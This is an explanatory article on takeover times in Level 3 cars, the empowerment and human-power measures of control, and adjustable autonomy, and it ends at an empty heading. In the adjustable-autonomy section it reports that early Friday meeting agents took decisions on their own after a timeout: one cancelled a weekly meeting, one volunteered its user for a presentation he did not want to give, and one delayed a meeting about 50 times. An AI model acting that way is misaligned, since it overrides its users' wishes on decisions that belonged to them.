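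The crew's checklist was also written for a situation with more time. Airbus had designed it for engine failures above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their flying time. It was three pages long, and the crew completed only about a third of it. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too damaged to recover, and the crew never reached the instructions for landing on water. Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator, before reaching that step in the checklist. This kept the electrical power on and preserved the computer protections against a stall. The NTSB recommended a separate checklist for engine failures at low altitude.

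### How a Level 3 car must hand back control

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). The rule at first applied only up to 60 km/h, but the version in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the source of the figures here, raised the limit to 130 km/h. Carmakers and suppliers are still proposing amendments, such as OICA and CLEPA's *UN R157* (2026), which is about how national authorities approve these systems.

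A handoff under the regulation normally goes like this:

1. The car issues a transition demand, the regulation's name for a takeover request. If it knows about the event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must give the alert early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. If the event is unexpected, such as roadworks, it must give the alert as soon as it detects the event.
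2. The car keeps driving and switches off any film or other entertainment on its own screens. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the lane.
3. No later than 4 seconds after the first alert, the car makes the alert more insistent.
4. If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the first alert.
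5. The car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally slowing by no more than 4 metres per second every second. It should stop in the safest place it can reach. If it cannot change lanes by itself, it stops in its own lane. The driver can still take over during this manoeuvre.

Ten seconds is therefore the minimum time the car must wait for the driver to take over, not a time budget. At 120 km/h, the car covers 333 metres in 10 seconds, and braking to a stop at the normal deceleration limit takes another 8.3 seconds and 139 metres. For a planned exit, the alert would have to come at least 472 metres ahead, which is just over 14 seconds at that speed, unless the car slowed down while waiting.

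In the lorry example, the car is only 233 metres from the lorry when it gives the alert. To stop with normal braking, it has to start slowing down 2.8 seconds later, about when the average driver takes over. The regulation allows this because the lorry is blocking the lane. If gentler braking would no longer prevent a collision, the car must make an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary.

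A car that meets the regulation should therefore be able to stop for the lorry without the driver's help. This is less dangerous than the situation in most takeover experiments, where the automation left the driver to deal with the obstacle. Those experiments still show how long people take to respond, but their crash rates would overstate the danger in a car that brakes for itself.

The car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately, without the 10-second wait, if it or its automation has a severe failure, such as a loss of power, failing brakes or a broken control unit. It might then be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements, but it must still try to hand over control safely.

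The car must also check throughout the journey that the driver can respond. It must issue a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also have detected at least two signs of availability in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it hasn't, it must warn the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

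### The regulation's model driver

Regulation 157 also holds the automation to the standard of a "competent and careful" human driver, so the car should avoid any collision that such a driver could have avoided. An annex gives two mathematical models of this driver as guidance.

In the first version, the model driver responds only by braking. If another car starts to move into the lane ahead, timing starts when that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane, which the regulation treats as the limit of normal wandering. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and 0.6 seconds to reach full braking. Braking begins after 1.15 seconds, by which time a car at 120 km/h has travelled 38 metres. Green's estimate for a driver responding to brake lights is slightly longer, at 1.25 seconds. Markkula's objection that it is unclear when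 a hazard begins still applies, but the regulation at least specifies which moment it uses.

The second version allows the driver to anticipate a collision and brake only as hard as necessary. For a stationary object ahead of a car at a steady speed v, its main formulas reduce to

safe distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 4)

unsafe distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6)

The first term in each formula is the distance the car covers during a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. The second is the braking distance, with comfortable braking of 4 m/s² in the first formula and maximum braking of 6 m/s² in the second. At 120 km/h, the safe distance is 25 + 139 = 164 metres and the unsafe distance is 25 + 93 = 118 metres. Between the two, the model driver brakes harder the closer the object is. If the object first comes into view at less than about 118 metres, the model driver cannot stop in time, and the regulation classes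 the collision as unpreventable for a human. The automation is still expected to avoid some of these collisions.

A driver returning from another task is much slower than this. In the BMW experiment with a 5-second budget, the crash appeared at 167 metres, far enough away for the model driver to stop comfortably. The average driver took over after 2.1 seconds, with 97 metres left, and would have needed almost the model's maximum braking to stop. It is reasonable to hold the automation to the standard of a driver who is already watching the road, because it monitors the road continuously. Boeing wrongly expected similar response times from pilots who first had to work out what was happening.

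### China's standard for 2027

China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 4 August 2026. According to a newspaper report, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), it is due to apply from 1 July 2027 to cars, buses and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not to automated parking. The automation must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver. The standard also specifies when and how the vehicle must carry out a minimal risk strategy. Level 3 systems must monitor whether the driver can take over.

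Xiong Lu, who heads the school of automotive and energy engineering at Tongji University, said that a Level 3 system must give the driver 10 seconds to take over in dangerous conditions it cannot handle. He was speaking in *L3、L4级自动驾驶，离我们还有多远？* (2026), an interview with 央视新闻, the news service of China's state broadcaster.

This requirement probably works more like the UN rule than its wording suggests, with the car braking or keeping control while it waits for the driver. Taken literally, it is stricter than the UN rule, because the car would have to recognise every such danger 10 seconds ahead, which no sensor could do when another car suddenly swerves into the lane. Xiong also said the standard's target is about one accident in 10,000 hours of driving, but he gave no target for how often drivers should succeed in taking over.

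### What drivers get and what the law expects

Mercedes-Benz gives drivers of its Level 3 system 10 seconds to resume control, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*. That is the UN minimum, with no extra time for slower drivers. A manufacturer could wait longer, since the regulation sets no upper limit in the normal case.

Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers to turn their attention away from the road while such a system is driving. They must stay alert enough to take back control "without delay" when the system requests it, or when it is obvious that the system should no longer be in use. Drivers could therefore have to act before any alert sounds, for example if they hear a loud bang from a tyre.

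German civil law defines "without delay" as without culpable hesitation. Under that definition, a court could excuse a driver who needed 8 seconds to look up and understand the traffic, but not one who spent those 8 seconds finishing an email. A driver who had fallen asleep would already have broken the duty to stay alert.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but only until the transition period after an alert to take over runs out. Legal responsibility can therefore return before the driver has a good grasp of the traffic. A fixed deadline makes it easier to establish who was responsible in a crash, but it doesn't help the driver take over sooner.

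### Is ten seconds enough?

The case for 10 seconds is fairly strong for a driver who is awake. Average takeover times in experiments with urgent takeovers are mostly between 2 and 4 seconds, and about 1% of drivers or fewer would need more than 10 seconds, according to the earlier lognormal estimates. Ten seconds also leaves time for the manoeuvre. According to the equation from the Delft experiment, a total of 10 seconds would be enough for anyone who takes over within about 4.5 seconds.

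A longer warning might help less than it seems, because some people would spend the extra time on whatever they were already doing. The Delft researchers cite an experiment in which drivers were most satisfied with 7 seconds, while those given 9 paid more attention to their other task. A longer warning of an unexpected event also requires sensors with more range, an additional 36 metres for every extra second at 130 km/h.

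Critics of a single fixed takeover time point to how much drivers and situations differ. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* cites the 19.79-second average in support, but that average came from the unhurried 60-second countdown experiment. The 79-year-old who did not respond during a phone-like conversation is better evidence, since that driver had only 7 seconds and was awake. A two-stage alert might help, with an early warning to get ready and a later one to act. Regulation 157's escalation after 4 seconds is different, because its first alert is already a request to take over.

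Sleep is a more serious problem, since drivers made more errors after Tomzig and colleagues woke them from deeper sleep. Monitoring should detect many sleeping drivers, but not immediately. If a driver gives a last sign of being awake just before dozing off, the UN rule's outer limits would allow 30 seconds before the car warns the driver, 15 more before it issues a transition demand, and another 10 before it starts to stop. At 120 km/h, the car would travel 1.8 kilometres in those 55 seconds. This does no harm if the automation can handle the road ahead, but if it meets something after 40 seconds that it cannot handle, it will issue a transition demand to a sleeping driver.

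A Level 3 car has to cope if the driver doesn't respond. This requirement deals well with a driver who stays asleep, and it is the biggest difference from the 737 MAX. An airliner can't pull over and wait for its pilots to work out what is wrong, so Boeing's safety assessment depended much more on the response it assumed from them. In a Level 3 car, a driver who takes 15 seconds to respond may find that the car is already braking.

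The reply is less convincing for a driver who wakes up and grabs the wheel after 8 seconds. Under the UN rule, holding the wheel and overriding the steering or the pedals normally switches the automation off. The driver has then responded in time but may still be half asleep, and the car will not carry out the minimal risk manoeuvre. The driver might be safer if the car kept control and stopped.

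Stopping also has risks. A car that cannot change lanes by itself may come to rest in the middle of a motorway, as the Honda did in San Antonio and the Hyundai in Philadelphia. Hazard lights make it easier to see, but drivers using Level 2 automation have hit stopped vehicles whose lights were flashing. A car that can reach the hard shoulder has a much better fallback, which the 2023 version of the regulation permits but does not require.

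The fallback is least reliable after a severe failure, because the manoeuvre may need the same brakes, power supply or computer that has just failed. In that case the car does not have to wait 10 seconds, and it may not be able to stop safely by itself. The driver may then have to act within a few seconds, without help from the automation, much as the 737 MAX pilots did.

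## Measuring only the options a person can use in time

UN Regulation No. 157 gives a driver a number of seconds to take back control. Some AI researchers want a more general measure of how much control a person has at a given moment, which an AI system could then try to keep high. In a handoff, that measure should exclude actions the person is too slow to take, but the usual calculation includes them.

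### Control as a communication channel

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much an agent can influence what happens to it. They wanted a general drive that could guide an animal or a robot without a specific task, and they noted that sugar for a bacterium, status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all bring more options. Counting actions would measure options poorly, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results, so they treated the link between actions and results as a communication channel. The sender chooses an action, the receiver sees only what happens later, and the measure is how much the receiver can learn about the choice from the result.

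Mutual information expresses this in bits:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state S for someone who does not know the action. H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does. The difference depends on how often the agent picks each action, so Klyubin and colleagues take the highest value that any pattern of choices could give. Engineers call this the channel capacity:

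empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A can be a whole sequence of actions, and S is then what the agent's sensors register after the last one. If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results the agent can produce. A driver who can reliably continue, brake, move left or move right has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If nothing the driver did had any effect, empowerment would be 0.

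The formula contains no goals, which makes it appealing to someone building an assistant. An assistant that guesses what a person wants can guess wrong. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains that an assistant may be able to help without guessing if it keeps many futures open. *AvE* (2020) turned this into a working method and tested it with real users in a simulated remote-control task. The method used an approximation because exact capacity takes too long to compute for that kind of experiment. There is also some evidence that people care about empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more of it.

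### Where the reaction time goes missing

Klyubin and colleagues explain their formula by imagining an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions, starting at a chosen moment. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that reacts in a few milliseconds. But if a driver is reading when the alert sounds, the formula counts sequences that would have to begin while the driver is still reading.

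Hard braking from 120 km/h takes 69 metres. A model that assumes the driver can brake immediately therefore counts stopping as an option whenever the lorry is at least 69 metres away. A driver who needs 2.9 seconds to take over travels 97 metres before braking, so can stop only if the lorry is at least 166 metres away when the alert sounds. Between those distances, the model counts an option that this driver does not have. The range is somewhat narrower in practice, since people hurry when the obstacle is close, but even with a takeover time of 2.1 seconds it still spans 70 metres.

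A related mistake is to treat the automation's actions as the person's. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) describes a small simulated world in which an outside schedule drives events that the agent cannot affect. Treating the schedule as the agent's own choice gives 1 bit of empowerment, while the correct model gives 0. Similarly, in the seconds after an alert, the automation may still be turning the car's wheel instead of the driver.

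Tsiokos also limits the calculation to sequences of actions that the agent has enough resources to complete. Time could be treated the same way, so that the calculation counts only the options a person can use in the time available.

Mandischer, Usai and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas*, include time in their definition of a capability. They work on robots that assist people, including people with disabilities, and hold that someone who lacks the resources to act does not have the capability at all. They count time as an environmental resource, along with things like room to move. In one of their examples, a driver approaching a slowing car who wants to swerve can do so only if there is enough time.

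A driver who reacts too late still knows how to swerve. Mandischer and colleagues account for this by separating capacity, the most a person can do regardless of the situation, from performance, what the person does in a particular task and setting. A handoff does not change the driver's capacity, but it can reduce performance to nothing for a few seconds. The definition does not specify how much time is enough, so applying it requires measurements like those from the takeover experiments.

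### What a person can still do with old information

A person acting on information that is τ seconds old can still move, but loses the options that depend on more recent information. For example, a driver who decided a minute ago to leave at the next exit can steer onto the slip road at the right moment, even if they react slowly.

Suppose one of the lanes beside the car is free and the other has a car in it, with an equal chance of either arrangement. The driver can stop, pass the lorry safely or hit the other car, and empowerment counts all three outcomes equally. A driver who knows which lane is free can bring about any of them, which gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. A driver who has not yet seen the other car can still stop, because braking works whichever lane is free, but steering to either side now leads to a safe pass half the time and a collision half the time. That leaves a choice between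 stopping and steering without knowing the result, which is 1 bit.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) state in *Empowerment* that an agent that knows the full state of the world has average empowerment at least as high as one that knows only part of it, which in turn has at least as much as one that knows nothing about it. The theory therefore already accounts for missing information, which a reaction delay can cause.

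A delay can also go directly into versions of empowerment that let a person adjust along the way. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use such a version. The chance of each action in it may depend on everything that has happened so far:

p(action at step t | earlier actions, states up to step t − 1)

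With a delay of d steps, the person's action would depend only on states up to step t − 1 − d. The delay can lower the maximum but never raise it, because a person without the delay could ignore the latest d states and make the same choices.

For a handoff, the calculation also has to hold fixed whatever the driver had already committed to before the alert could affect their actions. Otherwise, the delayed driver could still happen to brake just as the alert sounds, and the maximum would count this as an option.

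### Adding recent actions to the state

Computer scientists usually describe a series of choices as a Markov decision process, in which the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the action that takes effect in it. A delay breaks this rule, because the next state now depends on an action from some time ago. The standard repair is to make those earlier actions part of the state. In *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021), the enlarged state for a delay of m steps is

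xₜ = (present state, m pending actions)

The pending actions form a queue. At each step the oldest action takes effect, whatever the person chooses now, and the new choice is added to the back of the queue.

This describes a delay between choosing and moving. If the delay is in perception, the enlarged state contains the last state the person saw and the actions they have taken since. The two descriptions are equivalent for a constant delay. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) credits this result to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht. The two delays also add, according to *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), so a single delay of 0.5 seconds can replace a 0.2-second delay in seeing and a 0.3-second delay in moving. The perception version resembles the optimal control model of a pilot.

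*Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) proves that acting without delay in the enlarged process gives every sequence of states and rewards the same probability as acting with the delay in the original process. We can therefore calculate empowerment with the existing formula, starting from the enlarged state and counting as inputs only the choices the person makes from now on.

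Including the queue of pending actions in each state greatly increases the number of states. With steps of 0.1 seconds and four possible actions, a delay of 0.3 seconds turns every state into 4³ = 64 states, and a delay of 2.9 seconds turns it into 4²⁹, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. But a driver who has been reading starts with only one of these queues, 29 steps of leaving the car alone. The driver can't change those steps once the alert sounds, so if the last chance to stop comes during them, the calculation correctly excludes stopping.

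A fixed queue is still too simple a model of real drivers, because their takeover times vary widely and depend on the traffic. It is easier to estimate how likely the driver is to act before the deadline.

### Four outcomes and one probability

The four outcomes are again that the car continues, brakes, moves left or moves right. Suppose a driver who chooses to brake, move left or move right does so in time with probability p, which could come from the distributions of takeover times in the pooled studies. Otherwise the car continues. A driver who chooses to continue always succeeds.

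If the driver chooses a manoeuvre with probability q, split equally between the three, the car actually makes one with probability x = qp. The uncertainty about the outcome is

H(S) = h(x) + x log₂ 3

where h is the binary entropy, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event:

h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

The first term covers whether the car makes a manoeuvre at all, and the second covers which one. Someone who knows what the driver chose is still unsure whether a manoeuvre will happen in time, so

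H(S|A) = q h(p) = x h(p)/p

Subtracting gives the mutual information:

I(A; S) = h(x) + x log₂ 3 − x h(p)/p

This is highest when x/(1 − x) = 3 · 2^(−h(p)/p), and the capacity is then

C = log₂(1 + 3 · 2^(−h(p)/p))

If the driver has a 50% chance of acting in time (p = 0.5), h(p) is 1 and h(p)/p is 2. The capacity is then log₂(1 + 3/4) = 0.81 bits, less than half of the 2 bits we would calculate if we ignored the delay. The capacity is 1.63 bits for p = 0.9 and 0.16 bits for p = 0.1.

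The formula needs a small correction for very slow drivers. When p is below about 0.174, the best x would require q to be greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability, so the true maximum is at q = 1, where the capacity is p log₂ 3. At p = 0.1, the correction doesn't change the result to two decimal places.

If some manoeuvres take longer than others, each contributes its own term 2^(−h(p)/p) in place of the 3 equal ones. A driver who can brake in time nine times out of ten, but can complete each of the two lane changes in time only half as often as they try, has log₂(1 + 0.70 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1.14 bits. This case is closer to that of a driver who has just looked up, although it still assumes that a late driver does nothing. If the driver panicked and steered into the wrong lane, the outcome would reveal even less about the choice.

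### Counting goals the person can reach

Even after correcting for the delay, capacity counts all influence as equally valuable. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case where this badly misleads an assistant. In one arrangement, a person can flip one of seven useless switches, or none, at each of three steps. That gives eight possibilities, or 3 bits, per step and 9 bits in total. In the other arrangement, the person can reach one of four goals at any one of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the switches, although the person could then reach none of their goals. Similarly, a driver who can no longer avoid the lorry may still be able to work the wipers and the radio, and capacity would count that influence.

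Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead. The assistant does not need to know which goal a person has. It considers many possible goals and asks how likely the person would be to attain each one if they were pursuing it. For this it needs a model of how people behave. Individual power is

power = log₂ (sum over goals of C^ζ)

where C is the person's capability for a goal, meaning the probability of attaining it, with a discount for the time it takes. The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1.

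In the driving example each of the four outcomes can be a goal. The capability is 1 for continuing and p for each manoeuvre, if the discount is negligible. With ζ = 2, the driver's power is

log₂(1 + 3p²)

(Heitzig and Potham normally require the present state to satisfy at least one possible goal. They drop this condition when they compare their measure with channel capacity, and the example has to drop it too.)

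The behaviour model has to represent reaction time, because the discount can't. At 1% per second, the discount lowers a capability by about 3% for a delay of 2.9 seconds, but the capability should fall to zero if that delay makes the driver miss the deadline.

The exponent ζ sets how much the measure favours reliable options. For example, when ζ = 1, a set of two outcomes that a person can always attain and a set of four that they can each attain half the time are each worth 1 bit. When ζ = 2, the two certain outcomes are still worth 1 bit, but the four unreliable ones are worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

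Heitzig and Potham recommend a value of 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who can choose freely among four outcomes has 2 bits, and someone who gets the same outcome whatever they do has 0. If chance alone picks one of the four, the measure gives −2 bits, equal and opposite to the first case. This symmetry is not evidence that people value reliability to exactly this degree.

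### Why the two measures differ for slow drivers

The table compares the measures in bits. The axioms rule out ζ = 1, so its column serves only to separate the effect of the exponent from the effect of using goals.

| Probability of acting in time | Channel capacity | Goal-based power, ζ = 1 | Goal-based power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 1.89 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
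| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.043 | 0.0004 |

Capacity and power with ζ = 2 are exactly equal at p = 0.5. For quicker drivers, power is higher because occasional failures reduce capacity more. When the car continues, an observer cannot tell whether the driver wanted it to or reacted too late. This ambiguity matters for communication, but the driver can still attain a goal nine times out of ten.

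For slow drivers the order reverses. Capacity measures how much an observer could learn over many repetitions, so even rare successes count. The car moves left only if the driver chose left, so each success identifies one of three choices and gives log₂ 3 bits. Successes happen a fraction p of the time, so capacity is proportional to p. Power with ζ = 2 falls with p². If the chance of acting in time drops from 10% to 1%, capacity falls to a tenth of its value and power to about a hundredth.

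A driver facing a lorry gets only one attempt, so an average over many attempts is of little use. This favours the goal-based measure, whose near-zero score at p = 0.1 fairly reflects that the driver cannot rely on any of the manoeuvres. But that score of 0.04 bits could also mislead, because a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a fatal crash matters a great deal. Neither measure replaces p itself or an estimate of how bad each outcome would be. Both also count carrying on into the lorry as one of the driver's four options.

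### Does channel capacity assume a fully rational person?

Heitzig and Potham argue that channel capacity "corresponds to fully rational actors", while their own measure, power, allows for human limits. They prove that if ζ = 1 and the person always picks the best action for the goal, power in a one-step choice is at least as high as capacity. Power can fall below capacity once the model includes human mistakes, because mistakes lower power but leave capacity unchanged.

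They also show that this can matter in practice. Suppose a robot decides how many options to offer someone who chooses somewhat randomly, where β measures how strongly the person favours the right one. With ζ = 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, or about 6 when β = 2. Beyond that, the person's mistakes outweigh the extra choice, but a robot that maximised capacity would still offer as many options as it could.

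The driving example shows why the argument depends on where the modeller puts the limitation. For a driver who acts in time in half of cases, the channel from movements that can start at once to outcomes has a capacity of 2 bits. The goal-based measure with ζ = 1 gives 1.32 bits because its behaviour model includes the lateness, so the inequality fails. If the channel for the same driver runs from what the driver decides to what the car does, it includes the lateness too. Its capacity is then 0.81 bits, and the inequality holds.

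The claim is therefore too strong for channel capacity in general, because the mathematics doesn't require the person to react promptly. The maximisation does assume that the person could use the best pattern of choices, but the channel can include slow perception, slow movement or slips between intention and action. To include these properly, the modeller needs much the same information about human behaviour as Heitzig and Potham do. Empowerment would still need no goals, but it would depend on the person as well as the machine and the road.

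The claim fairly describes how researchers normally use empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) defines empowerment over action sequences that begin in the present state, with no reaction delay. It applies this definition to "altruistic" agents that act to increase another agent's empowerment. In *AvE*, the pattern of choices that sets the score depends on the present state and never has to produce any behaviour, so the calculation doesn't check whether a person could carry it out in time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version that goes further, letting each action respond to everything up to the previous step.

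### Models that include a human delay, and models that could

Some of the most explicit models of human reaction time come from video game research that aimed to slow a machine down. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent that reacted within 2 frames, or 33 milliseconds, while people take over 200 milliseconds. To make it play more fairly, the researchers delayed its actions and gave it the recent frames and its own recent actions as input, much like the enlarged state above. The agent still played fairly well with a delay of 2 or 4 frames, but its performance dropped sharply at around 6 to 10 frames (100 to 167 milliseconds), which is still shorter than a person's reaction time.

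In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) gave an agent human-level reaction time in the same series of games. Standard methods did badly with the delay, so the researchers added a neural network that predicts the present from delayed observations, and tested the agent against professional players. Both projects model the delay carefully, but to build a player rather than to measure how much control a person has.

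Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power could include a reaction delay, but their formulas do not. The example behaviour model in their 2026 paper mentions limited information, imperfect execution and cognitive limits that vary with the situation. Its formulas combine habit with noisy choice, as do those in their 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Neither habit nor noisy choice is a good substitute for a reaction time.

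Random errors are a poor model of lateness, because a late driver does nothing, whereas a driver who makes random errors may swerve left when they meant to brake. Suppose the driver picks the intended one of the four actions half the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Every capability is then 0.5, including the one for continuing, and power with ζ = 2 is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. A driver who is late half the time can still always continue, so their power is 0.81 bits.

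A habit model works better for a single decision. If the driver's habit is to leave the car alone, and the driver follows it with probability 1 − p, the model reproduces the four-outcome example exactly. Over many short steps, it overestimates how many drivers act early, because the driver gets a new chance to act at every step. With steps of 0.1 seconds and an average wait of 2.9 seconds, the model predicts that about 30% of drivers would act within the first second, while the lognormal estimates for young adults put that share below 1%.

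The simplest fix is to keep the formula for power and add the time since the alert, or the queue of pending actions, to the state the behaviour model depends on. The driver's capability for stopping would then fall to zero when the remaining delay exceeded the time left to start braking, even though the pedal still worked.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopt the goal-based measure and assume that the person sees the full present state, so they would also need this change. They state that their guarantees apply to the modelled human and carry over to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. An assistant that used a behaviour model without a delay would assign the full 2 bits to a driver who had just looked up from a book. The standard use of channel capacity leads to the same mistake.

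## When an assistant should hand over, wait or keep control

An assistant that can estimate how likely a person is to respond in time must still decide whether to ask them to take over. Designers have traditionally settled this in advance, for example by giving each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine, or by automating everything they can. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, questions such fixed divisions of labour. They suit handoffs poorly because a driver who is the better choice with 10 seconds to spare may be the worse one with 3.

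### Comparing a handoff with keeping control

Let T be the time left for the person to begin a response that would still work, and p(T) the probability that they begin one by then. In the lorry example, T is about 2 seconds shorter than the time to impact, because the car needs room to stop. A handoff is worth

p(T) × (value of a timely response) + (1 − p(T)) × (value of a late response)

and the assistant should hand over if this is more than the value of acting itself.

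Suppose a timely response is worth 100, because the driver can change lanes and carry on, and a late one is worth 0, because the car hits the lorry. If the car acts by itself, the result is worth 80, because it can only stop in its lane, where someone may run into it. These values are invented, but the probabilities come from the earlier lognormal estimate for young adults in moderate traffic.

| Time left to respond | Chance of responding in time | Value of handing over | Value of the car acting | Better choice |
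|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.49 | 49 | 80 | The car acts |
| 10 s | 0.998 | 99.8 | 80 | Hand over |

The choice flips when p(T) reaches 0.8, which for these drivers takes about 4.3 seconds. In general, the break-even probability is

(value of acting − value of a late response) / (value of a timely response − value of a late response).

If a failure has damaged the car's brakes or sensors and its own action is worth only 40, it should hand over even with only 3 seconds left, although the driver has just an even chance of responding in time.

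The table also assumes that the car does nothing while it waits. If it keeps braking, a late response might be worth 75 instead of 0, and a handoff at 3 seconds is then worth 87, more than the 80 for acting without asking. Much of the danger in a late handoff comes from the automation giving up control before the driver responds, which it often does not need to do.

However, a driver can respond in time but badly, as some of the hurried drivers in the BMW experiment did. If a rushed response is worth only 70, the car should act by itself no matter how likely the driver is to respond.

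*Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a similar criterion for deciding who should detect faults. It compares how often the person and the automation each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and weighs these mistakes by how serious they are and how common failures are. For example, suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The person misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal occasions, while the automation's rates are both 5%. If one occasion in 1,000 is a failure, the average harm per occasion, counting a false alarm as 1, is 0.21 for the person and 0.10 for the automation. If one in 100,000 is a failure, the averages are 0.01 and 0.05, so the person does better. The criterion doesn't include response time, but a designer could count a response that comes too late as a miss.

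### Plans that can take control back

An assistant can also ask its user, wait a while and then decide for itself. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, worked out the mathematics of such plans after a simpler method failed in their own office. Adjustable autonomy means that a system varies how much it decides by itself. Their research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants, each called Friday, to manage meetings. Friday had to decide whether to delay a meeting in case its user would be late. The user usually knew better but might not answer, leaving colleagues waiting.

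The first version of Friday learned from examples when to ask the user, and then waited indefinitely for an answer. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. One Friday then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give, and a third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, 5 minutes at a time.

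Scerri and colleagues replaced this with transfer-of-control strategies. In their notation, H means giving the decision to the human, A means giving it to the agent (the software), and D means allowing more time, for instance by delaying the meeting. H(5)A means the agent asks the human and makes the decision itself if they haven't answered within five minutes.

If the agent takes the decision back after R minutes, the expected value of the plan HA is

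∫₀ᴿ f(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(R)] × [Q_A − W(R)]

f(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and F(R) is the probability of an answer by time R. Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the penalty for waiting until t. The first term covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers no answer arriving in time. The original equation also lets the quality of each decision change over time.

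Differentiating with respect to R shows when to stop waiting. Another minute is worthwhile as long as

(chance of an answer in that minute) × (Q_H − Q_A) > (extra cost of waiting that minute).

Suppose the user's decision is worth 40 points more than the agent's, and waiting t minutes loses t²/2 points, so each further minute loses about t points. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took an average of 5 minutes to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. If an answer is equally likely to come at any moment, its chance per minute is 1/5 at a desk and 1/60 on a handheld device. The agent should stop waiting when the loss from another minute reaches the expected gain, which is 40 points times that chance. It should therefore wait 40/5 = 8 minutes for a user at a desk, but only 40/60 of a minute, or 40 seconds, for one on a handheld device.

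If each minute of waiting does the same harm, however, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting until it gets an answer, because its situation doesn't change as time passes. Taking control back makes sense when each minute does more harm than the last or an answer becomes less likely.

When deciding whether to wait for a driver, an assistant needs to integrate the driver's chance of responding over the whole time it could wait. That chance is close to zero in the first second after an alert and rises later, so an assistant that looked only one second ahead would stop waiting immediately.

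Delaying to give the user more time to answer has its own drawback. It helps most when the user is moderately likely to answer, because a user who is about to answer doesn't need the delay and one who is unlikely to answer at all won't benefit from it. Scerri and colleagues also prove that no single number of delays is best in every situation.

The table shows the expected values they calculated for three situations, in arbitrary units.

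| Situation | Agent decides at once | User decides, no time limit | Ask, then take the decision back | Ask, delay the meeting, then take it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away and playing a minor part | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses in the third column come from assuming that the loss from waiting grows exponentially, and no real meeting could cause losses that large. The comparisons between the other plans are more informative. Asking the user helps a lot when they are nearby, but it doesn't help when a large meeting is waiting for someone who probably won't answer.

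Ten people used the new version between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays by itself. The researchers report that it never repeated the first version's serious mistakes. Its remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary.

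This evidence is encouraging but informal, because the researchers were among the users and did not run the two versions side by side. The users also had minutes or days to answer, so the structure of the plans applies to a car better than the numbers do.

### Making time

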